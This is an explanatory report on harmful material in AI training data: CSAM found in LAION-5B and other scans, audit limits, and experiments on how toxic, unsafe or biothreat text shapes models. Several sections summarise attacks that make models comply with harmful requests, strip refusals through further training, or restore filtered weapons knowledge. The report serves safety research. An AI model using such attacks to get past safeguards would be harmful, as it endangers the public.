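LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the public web, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The nonprofit LAION took the links from Common Crawl and ran its own filters for illegal content before releasing them.

David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, investigated the dataset after a tip. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the AI researcher Alex Champandard had come across an entry with a suspicious Spanish caption. Thiel could not lawfully browse for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so for *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) he relied largely on hash-matching against known abuse images. Classifiers and searches for similar images produced further candidates, which outside bodies checked.

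The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, the following August, after working with Stanford and with child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada (LAION, 2024). 404 Media reported that matching the dataset against these partners' lists had removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Stanford had found, so better lists had more than doubled the count. Some of the links may have been dead by then, because such organisations work to get the images taken down.

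LAION describes the new version as cleaned of "known links to suspected CSAM", so it could still contain abuse images that nobody has reported, since those have no fingerprint on any list. Reissuing the dataset also did not change models already trained on the old one. Thiel praised the cleaned version but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway ML took down one of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, that same week.

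### What developers have found since

American companies must report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports.

People have interpreted Amazon's number in three ways. When figures for the first half of 2025 came out, it was unclear what they counted, and it was easy to assume they counted AI-generated images. In January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that Amazon had found the material while scanning training data. The story, which The Star ran as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), said that Amazon used an "over-inclusive threshold" and expected many false positives. Even so, a post at Stanford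 CIS, the university's centre for internet law, treated every report as a known image of a real victim. In April Amazon (2026) told the US senator Chuck Grassley that people had reviewed the 1,098,047 flagged items and confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. The other 99.6 per cent were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

Amazon's scan had the same problem with rare material as the invented filter. Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. If that means only two billion, its tool wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 1,800. That error rate is low by most standards, but it still produced 250 false alarms for every real image. Exact fingerprint matching needs no threshold, so a tool that has one presumably also accepts near matches, to catch cropped or resized copies.

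The false alarms hardly affected the training data, because Amazon removed everything it had flagged and a million harmless images are a trivial loss from billions. They were a problem for NCMEC, which received more than a million reports without the details it needs to trace an offender or get an image taken down. NCMEC has since said that Amazon's reports have improved markedly.

According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), companies other than Amazon made more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in training data in 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with an NCMEC official's statement to Bloomberg, two months before its publication, that these companies had made only "a handful". In the same story, Google and OpenAI said that their scans had found possible abuse material, which they reported. Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data, and Meta did not say whether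 it had found any. These answers mean little without knowing how many images each company scanned and how loosely its tool matched them, and Amazon's experience suggests that the number of reports can be a very poor guide to the number of confirmed images.

All these scans share LAION's limitation of missing images that NCMEC has never seen. NCMEC's staff check an image at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the shared list, which held 12.1 million fingerprints at the end of 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A close match to the list is therefore strong evidence.

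### Why the true residue is hard to know

The invented corpus still contains 2,000 harmful documents after filtering. An auditor who runs the same filter again at the same threshold will find none of them and could report a perfectly clean corpus. If the auditor instead uses a different classifier, it might normally catch 90 per cent of harmful documents. But these 2,000 have already slipped past one classifier, probably because they're subtle, so perhaps it catches 400. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless documents, that adds about 9,700 false alarms. The auditor then reports a contamination rate of 1 per cent, five times the true rate, despite having missed most of the harmful documents. Only people reading the flagged documents would discover the false alarms, and they'd have to read a large sample of the unflagged ones to discover the missed documents.

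Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to train HarmFormer, a smaller model cheap enough to filter a whole corpus. Its recall was 0.81, but GPT-4o had also labelled the test set. When compared with human experts, GPT-4o found 79 per cent of the toxic pages they found. If HarmFormer misses whatever GPT-4o misses, it would catch only about 64 per cent of what a person would, and an audit that used GPT-4o would not detect the toxic pages that both models miss.

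Random samples can easily miss rare content, even with a perfect labeller. The 2,236 links in LAION-5B are about one in every 2.6 million entries. If content occurs at rate p, the chance that a random sample of n entries contains none of it is roughly e^(−np), so a million random entries would have had a 68 per cent chance of including none of those links. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one, an auditor would need about 3/p entries, or nearly eight million. A sample large enough to measure pornography is therefore almost useless for measuring rarer content, such as abuse images or the recipe for a nerve agent.

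One alternative is to search the whole dataset. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a searchable index of 8.6 trillion tokens of the training data for Apertus, the open Swiss model. Such a search can find a single document if the searcher knows which words to look for, but common words match too many documents to help. The "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene" list that C4 uses matched about 660 million English documents, and the top three terms were "sex", "sexual" and "sexually".

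The three most common terms in the French results were "con", "péter" and "bitte", all rude in French. But "con" also means "with" in Spanish, "bitte" means "please" in German, and "péter" (to fart) becomes the name Peter because the index strips accents. If the search included pages in other languages, that could explain why the French list matched 202.5 million documents and the German list 14.9 million.

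Filtering and auditing are both less thorough outside the most widely used languages. Apertus's developers filtered toxic text in nine languages, but not in low-resource languages. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found very few documents with harmful terms in such languages, including only about 100 in Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria. However, their list has 22 terms for Kabyle and 403 for English, so the low count may reflect the short list as much as what people write in Kabyle. Some of the rarest and most worrying terms, names of chemicals with few uses other than as weapons, appeared in substantial numbers in languages other than English.

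Hostility that is only implied gets past both word lists and classifiers. For example, a landlord who writes that "we all know which families bring the rats" has used no listed word. Such writing probably contributes to GPT-4o's low recall on hate and ideological harm, although Mendu and colleagues attribute part of its trouble with hate to news pages that merely report a hateful remark. A filter that relies on vocabulary will tend to remove those news pages and keep the implied hostility.

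### Rewriting instead of removing

If deleting documents removes harmless text and still leaves harmful content behind, a curator might try rewriting them instead. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite hate speech so that it kept its meaning but lost its toxicity.

Asking the model to do this wasn't enough, so they added a second, small model that they had trained on the hate speech itself. As the main model writes each word, the software compares the two models' predictions. It then lowers the chance of the words that the toxic model favours most strongly by comparison, and does so more aggressively the further the two models diverge. It produces several candidate rewrites *y* of each text *a* and keeps the one with the highest value of

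Score = λ(1 − toxicity of *y*) + (1 − λ)(similarity of *y* to *a*)

with λ set to 0.5, so that the two goals count equally. The toxicity score comes from Detoxify, the open classifier, and the similarity score from software that compares the general content of two texts.

Shao and colleagues then trained four older models further on the rewritten text and gave them prompts about various social groups. GPT2-XL produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 54 per cent of prompts before this training and 18 per cent after it. The best rival method reduced this to 42 per cent. For LLaMA2-7B, training on the rewritten text reduced the figure from 59 to 16 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by only one to four percentage points.

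The writing got worse, though. Perplexity, a rough measure of clumsiness based on how hard a text is for another model to predict, rose from 17.5 to 21.5 for GPT2-XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 for LLaMA2-7B. The variety of word pairs in the models' output fell by about half. Shao and colleagues concede that rewriting can weaken tone, style, emotional intensity and sarcasm, and that they relied mainly on automatic measures rather than human readers. A wheelchair user might write, "Lovely, six steps up to the door, we cripples do enjoy a workout." A rewrite such as "The door has six steps, and disabled people enjoy exercise" would score well on both halves of the formula even though it turns a complaint into praise.

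The fall in toxicity is also less certain than it looks, because the experiment used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to score the models. Any hostility Detoxify can't detect would remain in the rewrites and go uncounted in the results. The models had also already been pre-trained on unrewritten text, so the experiment shows that brief further training on rewritten hate speech changes what such a model writes, but not that a developer could rewrite a whole corpus and pre-train on it.

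Trhlik and colleagues pre-trained small models from scratch on two versions of the BabyLM corpus. They had Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences in one version and deleted them from the other. Deletion significantly reduced the models' preference for stereotyped sentences but slightly lowered performance. Rewriting slightly improved performance but reduced the bias surprisingly little. They suggest that Llama may have introduced its own style and biases into the corpus.

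## How does toxic training data change a model's behaviour?

Some harmful text survives every filter, so it matters what a model learns from it. To study this, researchers train the same model several times, varying the amount of toxic material in the training data. Comparing finished models from different companies wouldn't isolate the effect, because they differ in too many other ways. Pre-training is expensive, so researchers mostly use models with one or two billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards.

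### Removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large set of such experiments for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4 and of the Pile, a collection that mixes web pages with books, code and research papers. Their copy of C4 had not been through its usual word-list filter, so it still contained plenty of obscenity. They scored the documents for toxicity with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the lowest-scoring documents.

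This table gives the results for C4. The changes are percentages relative to the model trained on everything.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
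| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but removed 39 per cent of the corpus. C4's word list cut toxic output by 25.6 per cent, slightly more than the 0.7 threshold did, but it discarded about 50 per cent more text.

Filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxic text, even after the researchers trained them further on labelled examples. This matters to anyone who wants to use such a model to moderate a forum. Most of the loss was on DynaHate, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers. On its hardest round, the strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6, while on two other datasets it lowered scores by less than two points. Apparently, a model trained on little abusive text can learn to recognise obvious abuse from a few examples but struggles when the abuse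 is disguised.

Strict filters leave less text to train on, which could explain some of the damage by itself. It can't easily explain all of it, because the inverse filter also removed text and the model improved at both recognition and answering questions. A quality filter that discarded more than half of C4 slightly improved question answering too. (It also made the model's output more toxic, so a developer who filters only for quality may be adding to the problem.)

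Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also used Perspective for both the filtering and much of the grading, so that grading would miss the same kinds of toxic text as the filter.

They advised developers to prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxic text during pre-training, even by favouring such text in the training data, and to curb toxic output afterwards. They didn't test whether methods for curbing that output work as well on a model trained on more toxic text.

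### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested how toxic training data changes a model's behaviour. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism and obscenity, in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent. Because the amount of C4 stayed the same, a loss of ordinary text can't explain the results. They trained each mixture twice, from different random starting points.

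"When Bad Data Leads to Good Models" treats C4 as almost free of toxicity. Mendu and colleagues' audit found that about 2 per cent of C4's pages were toxic, so the "0 per cent" model, which was trained without 4chan data, had still seen some abuse.

The idea behind the experiment concerns how a model stores concepts. Inside a language model, each stretch of text becomes a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in that space, and the further a text lies in that direction, the more toxic it is as far as the model can tell. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts end up pointing in similar directions. Li and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it for a concept *i* as

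E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over all other concepts j

where each v is an arrow of length 1 in the concept's direction. A value of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to every other, and 1 means that it shares a line with one of them.

Suppose a model was trained on so little abusive text that its direction for toxicity nearly coincides with its direction for frank medical talk about bodies, with an entanglement of 0.8. Software that pushes the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from medicine, and the model gets worse at answering frank medical questions. If training on more examples of abuse reduces the entanglement to 0.2, the same push does a quarter of the damage.

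Li and colleagues first checked this in a toy model that had to represent twelve features in four dimensions. Even with the best possible spacing, the average entanglement would be at least √((12 − 4) / ((12 − 1) × 4)), or about 0.43, and in practice it was around 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added examples.

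The evidence in Olmo-1B is less direct. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using only the activity of single attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. On average, these classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan data than for the clean model. But the 4chan model had more heads whose classifiers were very accurate, and those heads are the ones that matter for steering.

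Steering shifts the activity of 30 selected heads away from toxicity by a small, medium or large amount while the model writes. It doesn't change the trained model's parameters. Li and colleagues compared steering with three other treatments: an instruction in the prompt to be respectful; supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example answers; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers with the better one marked.

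The toxicity scores in the table run from 0 to 100. Perspective assigned them to the text the models wrote when given openings from Toxigen, a dataset of harmless and hostile statements about 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for both toxicity and loss.

| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
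|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after each treatment.

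The size of the benefit depends heavily on both the treatment and the test. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 20 points lower than the clean one, and with DPO it scored 11 points lower. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap was under 2 points, which could be due to chance. On a second set of openings, Real Toxicity Prompts, the gap was about 17 points for DPO and 5 for weak steering. A developer who relied on supervised fine-tuning would therefore take on a more toxic base model with almost no benefit.

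Strong steering brought toxicity close to zero but made the model much worse at predicting English. At a loss of 2.62, the model is about as uncertain over each token as if 14 tokens were equally likely (e^2.62 ≈ 14). At 3.23, the equivalent number is 25. Some of the drop in toxicity therefore comes from this damage to the model. Weak steering is better evidence for Li and colleagues' case, because the weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model and weak steering did far less damage.

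The steered models' toxicity rose again once 4chan text exceeded 10 per cent, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the best Toxigen score came at 15 per cent. Li and colleagues call 10 per cent a sweet spot for a model and corpus of this size, and expect the right figure to differ for other models and corpora. The added text had little effect on the models' general ability, and average scores on eight standard tests stayed at 51 or 52 per cent.

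They also attacked the models with software that searches for character strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about four times in five on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46 per cent of requests for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the 4chan model. They used only 200 requests, so the difference between the two models could easily be chance.

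The benefit also depends on steering, which anyone who downloads an open model can switch off. The model's score would then rise from 41.40 to 49.50.

### Unsafe images

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a similar experiment with an image generator. They collected 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other image generators, and labelled them with LlavaGuard, an open classifier for unsafe images. It flagged 96,000 (1.2 per cent) for content such as nudity, violence and weapons. They then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on seven versions of the collection.

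Each finished model produced 10,000 images. Nine thousand of the prompts were adversarial, meaning they were likely to draw out unsafe content, and a thousand were ordinary.

| Training images | Unsafe among them | Share unsafe | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 8 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 9 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
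| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

To reach 5 and 9.6 per cent in the large collections, the researchers repeated unsafe images they already had.

Unsafe output rises quickly at first and then levels off. Going from no contamination to 1.2 per cent adds about 4 points, while going from 5 to 9.6 per cent adds less than one. Friedrich and colleagues summarise this with a curve,

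q = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

where p is the percentage of unsafe training images and q the percentage of unsafe output. When p is 1.2, the fraction equals one half, so half of the possible increase has already happened at the contamination rate the collection started with. On this curve, a curator who halves a contamination rate of 10 per cent gains very little, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last one or two per cent. The curve has four adjustable numbers and the experiment only four different proportions, so it describes these models well but is a shaky basis for predicting others.

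On ordinary prompts, between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of each model's images were unsafe, and the rate was unrelated to the training data. But the contamination does change what people get when they try to get unsafe content, whether out of malice or because they want to see it.

Removing unsafe images from the training data did not lower the quality of the generated pictures on any standard measure. This differs from Longpre and colleagues' finding for text, though most of their filters removed a much larger share of the corpus.

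### Proportion or count

A curator might wonder whether to worry about the share or the number of unsafe images. These normally rise together, so Friedrich and colleagues designed pairs of collections that separate share from number.

Two models were trained with the same 96,000 unsafe images, one in a collection of 8 million images and the other in a collection of 1 million. Unsafe output was 20.6 per cent for the first and 26.2 per cent for the second. In another pair, unsafe images made up 1.2 per cent of both collections, so the larger collection had eight times as many. Unsafe output was 20.6 per cent for the larger collection and 21.5 per cent for the smaller, a difference small enough to be chance. Unsafe output therefore depended on the share of unsafe images rather than their number, at least in collections of 1 to 8 million images. The model trained on only 100,000 images produced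 more unsafe output than its share of unsafe images would predict, perhaps because such a small collection has too little variety.

The real cause might be how often the model trained on unsafe images. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. It therefore trained on each image about 26 times when the collection held 1 million images, and about three times when it held 8 million. The 96,000 unsafe images came up about 2.5 million times in training on the small collection and about 300,000 times on the large one.

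To check whether the proportion of contaminated data matters more than how often the model sees it, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model at 0.6 per cent contamination for twice as long. Its unsafe output barely changed, rising from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent, whereas a model trained for the normal time with twice the proportion reached about 20 per cent. This suggests that proportion matters more, but the evidence is one training run and a gap of little more than one percentage point.

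If the result holds for larger datasets, a developer can make a dataset ten times larger at the same contamination rate without making the model less safe, even though the dataset will then contain ten times as many unsafe images.

### Why unsafe output remains at zero

A model whose training data contained no flagged images still produced unsafe ones for 16.6 per cent of prompts. LlavaGuard, the classifier used to flag images, may have missed some, so Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the dataset using only images that four different classifiers all judged safe. This removed another 14.7 per cent of the images, but unsafe output fell only to 13.6 per cent. Even this drop is uncertain, because five versions of the original clean model, trained from different random starting points, averaged between 14.5 and 19.3 per cent.

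Another possible cause, the use of AI-generated images, seems unlikely because a model trained on 1.5 million real photographs that LlavaGuard classified as safe did worse, at 23.1 per cent.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model assembles unsafe images from safe parts. Training images of kitchen knives, spilled red paint and people lying on the floor supply most of the parts of a murder scene. Whether a prompt gives an unsafe image also depends partly on chance. When the researchers ran 256 prompts 16 times each on a clean model, 40 per cent of the prompts gave both safe and unsafe images, and only 2 per cent gave an unsafe image every time.

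Part of the remainder comes from the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers for the image model. The researchers had not trained it, and it had learned about violence and sex from its own training data. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to discard unsafe concepts, lowered the clean model's rate to 9.6 per cent.

Some of the remaining unsafe output may also be false alarms. The four classifiers' estimates of the clean model's unsafe output ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent, although unsafe output rose with contamination on all four. A quarter of the way through training, when its pictures were presumably still crude, the clean model's rate was about 30 per cent, and the researchers note that LlavaGuard can flag damaged images as unsafe. The increase with contamination is therefore much better established than the exact rate at zero contamination.

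The effect also depends on the kind of content. Weapons made up 37.5 per cent of the unsafe training images, but raising contamination from zero to 9.6 per cent increased the share of output showing weapons by less than one percentage point. The shares showing nudity and violence each rose by more than two points. Output classed as hateful or as self-harm showed no clear relation to the overall contamination rate. A model probably needs to have seen naked bodies to draw one well, but whether a picture humiliates someone depends on how ordinary elements are combined.

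### Harmless fine-tuning

Developers rarely release an image model straight after pre-training. Friedrich and colleagues trained all seven models further on Alchemist, a set of about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers labelled safe. Every model became less safe. Among the models pre-trained on large collections, the one trained on clean data worsened most, with its share of unsafe images rising from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent. The share for the model trained on the most contaminated data rose from 26.4 to 32.2 per cent.

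The researchers point out that the gap between those two models narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points, so most of the benefit of filtering remained. But the gap between the clean model and the one trained on the unfiltered collection, which matters more to a curator, fell from 4.0 points to 1.3. By that measure, training on three thousand attractive images erased about two-thirds of what filtering had gained.

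They suggest that the extra training made the models more skilled and realistic, and so better at drawing unsafe scenes along with everything else.

### Do the two experiments conflict?

Li and colleagues seem to recommend adding toxic data, while Friedrich and colleagues recommend removing it. Both found that, before any later treatment, a model trained on more toxic material produces more of it. They differ over what happens after that treatment, and the treatments they used were quite different.

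| | Li and colleagues | Friedrich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Text | Images with captions |
| Model size | 1 billion parameters | 1.2 billion, with one check at 3.6 billion |
| Toxic share added or kept | 0 to 25%, in steps of 5 | 0 to 9.6% |
| Judge | Perspective API | LlavaGuard, checked against three others |
| Later treatment | Mostly aimed at toxicity | Aimed at prettier pictures |
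| After treatment | The 10% model is less toxic than the clean one | The clean model is still the safest of the large-scale models |

Most of the disagreement is probably explained by what was done to the models after pretraining. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a clear representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it. Fine-tuning on attractive pictures doesn't steer a model away from anything, so their theory gives no reason to expect the benefit in that case.

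Friedrich and colleagues' test with SafeCLIP comes closer, since that encoder does target unsafe content. The model trained on clean images still produced less unsafe output than the one trained on contaminated images (9.6 per cent against 13.0 per cent). But SafeCLIP works on the prompt and doesn't use whatever the image model has learned about unsafe pictures. Friedrich and colleagues also tried removing an "unsafe" direction from the encoder's output, much as Li and colleagues did inside their language model, and it made no difference. They ran that test only on the clean model, so it can't show whether the removal would have worked better on the contaminated one.

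The effect of toxic training data may also depend on whether a model produces text or images. A language model needs to recognise insults to avoid them, because insults use ordinary words and depend on context, whereas an image model trained without pornography is bad at generating it. If that's right, exposure would help most with context-dependent harms such as hate, and filtering would help most with concrete ones such as nudity. Friedrich and colleagues' results by category fit this, though no experiment has compared the two media directly.

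The smallest addition of toxic data that Li and colleagues tested was 5 per cent, all from one forum with its own slang, so their results don't show whether removing the one to five per cent of toxic pages in an ordinary web crawl helps or hurts. They also trained their models on roughly a thousandth as much text as was used for Reflection's Beam. Trillions of tokens may contain enough abuse for a model to learn a clear representation of it, even when the toxic share is very low. They measured their models' toxicity only with Perspective, which is poor at detecting politely worded contempt, so a steered model might have replaced slurs with polite contempt and still scored well.

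Friedrich and colleagues' results don't show what happens when a developer trains an image model to refuse unsafe requests. The only model they trained on real photographs was a clean one, so they didn't test whether the rise with contamination also occurs there. For legal reasons, they also left out images of child abuse. Neither experiment covers dangerous knowledge that developers hope a model never learns, such as how to make a pathogen.

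### Labelling and rewriting instead of deleting

Curators who accept that models need to know about harmful content can teach them about it without using raw 4chan data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of doing this while pre-training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web documents from 0 (harmless) to 5 and treated each document according to its score.

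Llama 3.1 rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks or the history. The researchers turned documents with scores of 4 and 5 into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives a reason, then turned those conversations into educational articles about why the behaviour is wrong. They also labelled unsafe text by inserting a special marker at about one position in twenty, so that a model trained on it learns to predict the marker near harmful content. As the model generates text, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and drops the half in which the marker is most likely to come next.

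All the models then went through ordinary assistant training, including some safety training, after which nearly all of them refused harmful requests. The differences appeared only when the researchers trained them a little further on school mathematics problems. This table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests.

| Pre-training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
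| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| With markers and SafeBeam as well | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest documents did worst. Maini and colleagues argue that it hadn't learned how to respond to harmful content because it had never seen any, which fits Li and colleagues' account. But the gap between the first two rows is only five points, and the safest subset also lacked whatever else the discarded documents contained.

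The larger gains further down the table came from adding examples of good behaviour. The third model was trained on rewritten versions of the harmful documents instead of the originals, and it still beat the unfiltered model. So raw toxic text isn't always necessary, and a careful description of it may be enough. The refusal conversations closely resemble what the test measures, so the improvement in that row is less surprising. The last row combines a change in the training data with a change in how the model generates text, so it doesn't show the effect of the labels alone. Introducing the labels only after pre-training gave a much worse result, around 30 per cent.

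Li and colleagues' comparisons include an older form of labelling, which marks each training text with how toxic it is and then prompts the trained model for non-toxic text. The better version lowered the Toxigen score to 19, nearly as good as weak steering of the 4chan model, but barely changed the score on Real Toxicity Prompts.

Here too, rewriting made the data somewhat less accurate. Maini and colleagues print an archive caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes such postcards as popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a mother tells her child that people did "very hurtful things" a long time ago. The printed part omits the town, the year and the souvenir trade, and puts the victims in trees that the caption doesn't mention. A model would learn more from the original, which was a plain historical record.

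A follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), also found that safe-only training backfired, but it isn't an independent replication, since all five authors had worked on the first study. It varied when the rewritten and labelled material first appeared. Some models were trained on this material from the start, others only after 20 or 60 per cent of pre-training, and one was trained on safe text alone throughout.

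With ordinary text generation, that last model was the least safe straight after pre-training, and the models given the material after 20 or 60 per cent of pre-training were the safest. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant. The safe-only model also scored lower on a trivia test, with 6.0 per cent against 12.7 for the model given the extra material from the beginning, although their averages over seven tests were close. An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, so the effects of timing and quantity can't be fully separated. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity can't be the whole explanation, because more material didn't consistently make models safer.

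Trhlik and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their BabyLM experiment, where deleting toxic sentences reduced stereotyped preferences much more than rewriting them did. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences from another copy of the corpus hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the toxic sentences were responsible for much of the bias. Their models were far smaller than Maini and colleagues' and had no assistant training, and the experiment measured which of two sentences a model gave a higher probability. Deletion may well reduce a model's stereotyped associations more than rewriting does, but leave it less able to refuse.

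Other work from 2026 supports adding good examples, whether or not curators remove bad ones. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) changed only the last stretch of pre-training, giving some models 500 million tokens of safety-related text and others ordinary web pages. After identical post-training, the first group's refusals had eroded less on all three tests, for example 7.2 against 11.8 on a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers had to discard nearly a fifth of the questions in another test because the safety text also contained them, a form of leakage that could inflate the results of any experiment of this kind. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports better behaviour from adding synthetic documents to an existing corpus, and notes that this doesn't obviously require filtering the rest.

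No experiment has yet trained separate models on raw, labelled and rewritten versions of the same toxic text, and another without that text, then given them all the same post-training. Some of the material for such an experiment exists. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Google's Gemini to rewrite messages from 100,000 discussions in the same 4chan collection that Li and colleagues used, with the aim of removing the abuse and keeping any useful knowledge.

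## Do dangerous knowledge and planted text call for stricter limits?

Anyone who knows ordinary English can write an insult, so abusive text teaches a model little that it couldn't work out from other writing. But instructions for making a pathogen consist of specific facts that few documents contain, and one correct answer could do far more damage than one rude answer. A contamination rate that is tolerable for swearing may therefore be too high for weapons instructions. Text about misbehaving AI, and text that someone plants in a corpus, may also need their own limits.

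### Filtering out biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their main concern was open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't monitor or recall the copies, and a user can remove a model's refusals with a little further training.

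To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 list key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Software then searched the corpus for those terms and found fewer than two in about 92 per cent of documents. In the full version of the filter, a classifier selects which of the other 8 per cent to remove. They used that classifier only on the last stretch of training data, where it roughly halved the number of documents removed. In the main corpus they deleted every document with two or more terms, because they preferred removing too much to missing something. That rule could easily remove harmless documents, such as a leaflet on food hygiene.

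They measured the effect with WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, when guessing should score 25. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format. Their scores on other subjects, reading and common sense did not decline overall.

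The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after pre-training had usually failed within a few hundred. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot, since the attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP materials cost more than $200,000 to make.

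Another, simpler weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it is given. When the researchers gave a filtered model a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the model could use it much as the unfiltered model could. A model that can search the web may therefore be able to find and use dangerous information that was filtered out of its training data.

### Facts and propensities

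These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, whose model trained only on the safest documents complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what the filter is meant to prevent. Rudeness and a willingness to help with harmful requests are propensities that require no precise knowledge, so a model can develop them from harmless text, and examples of bad behaviour may help it learn what to avoid. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a small set of documents, so a model that never trains on those documents has little from which to infer it.

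To check this, O'Brien and colleagues attacked Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to retrain than the unfiltered ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues still call their explanation speculation, and it rests on comparing models that differ in size, data and tests.

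Dangerous and harmless documents may also be hard to separate, because language models are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from scattered pieces. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless documents that pass a filter.

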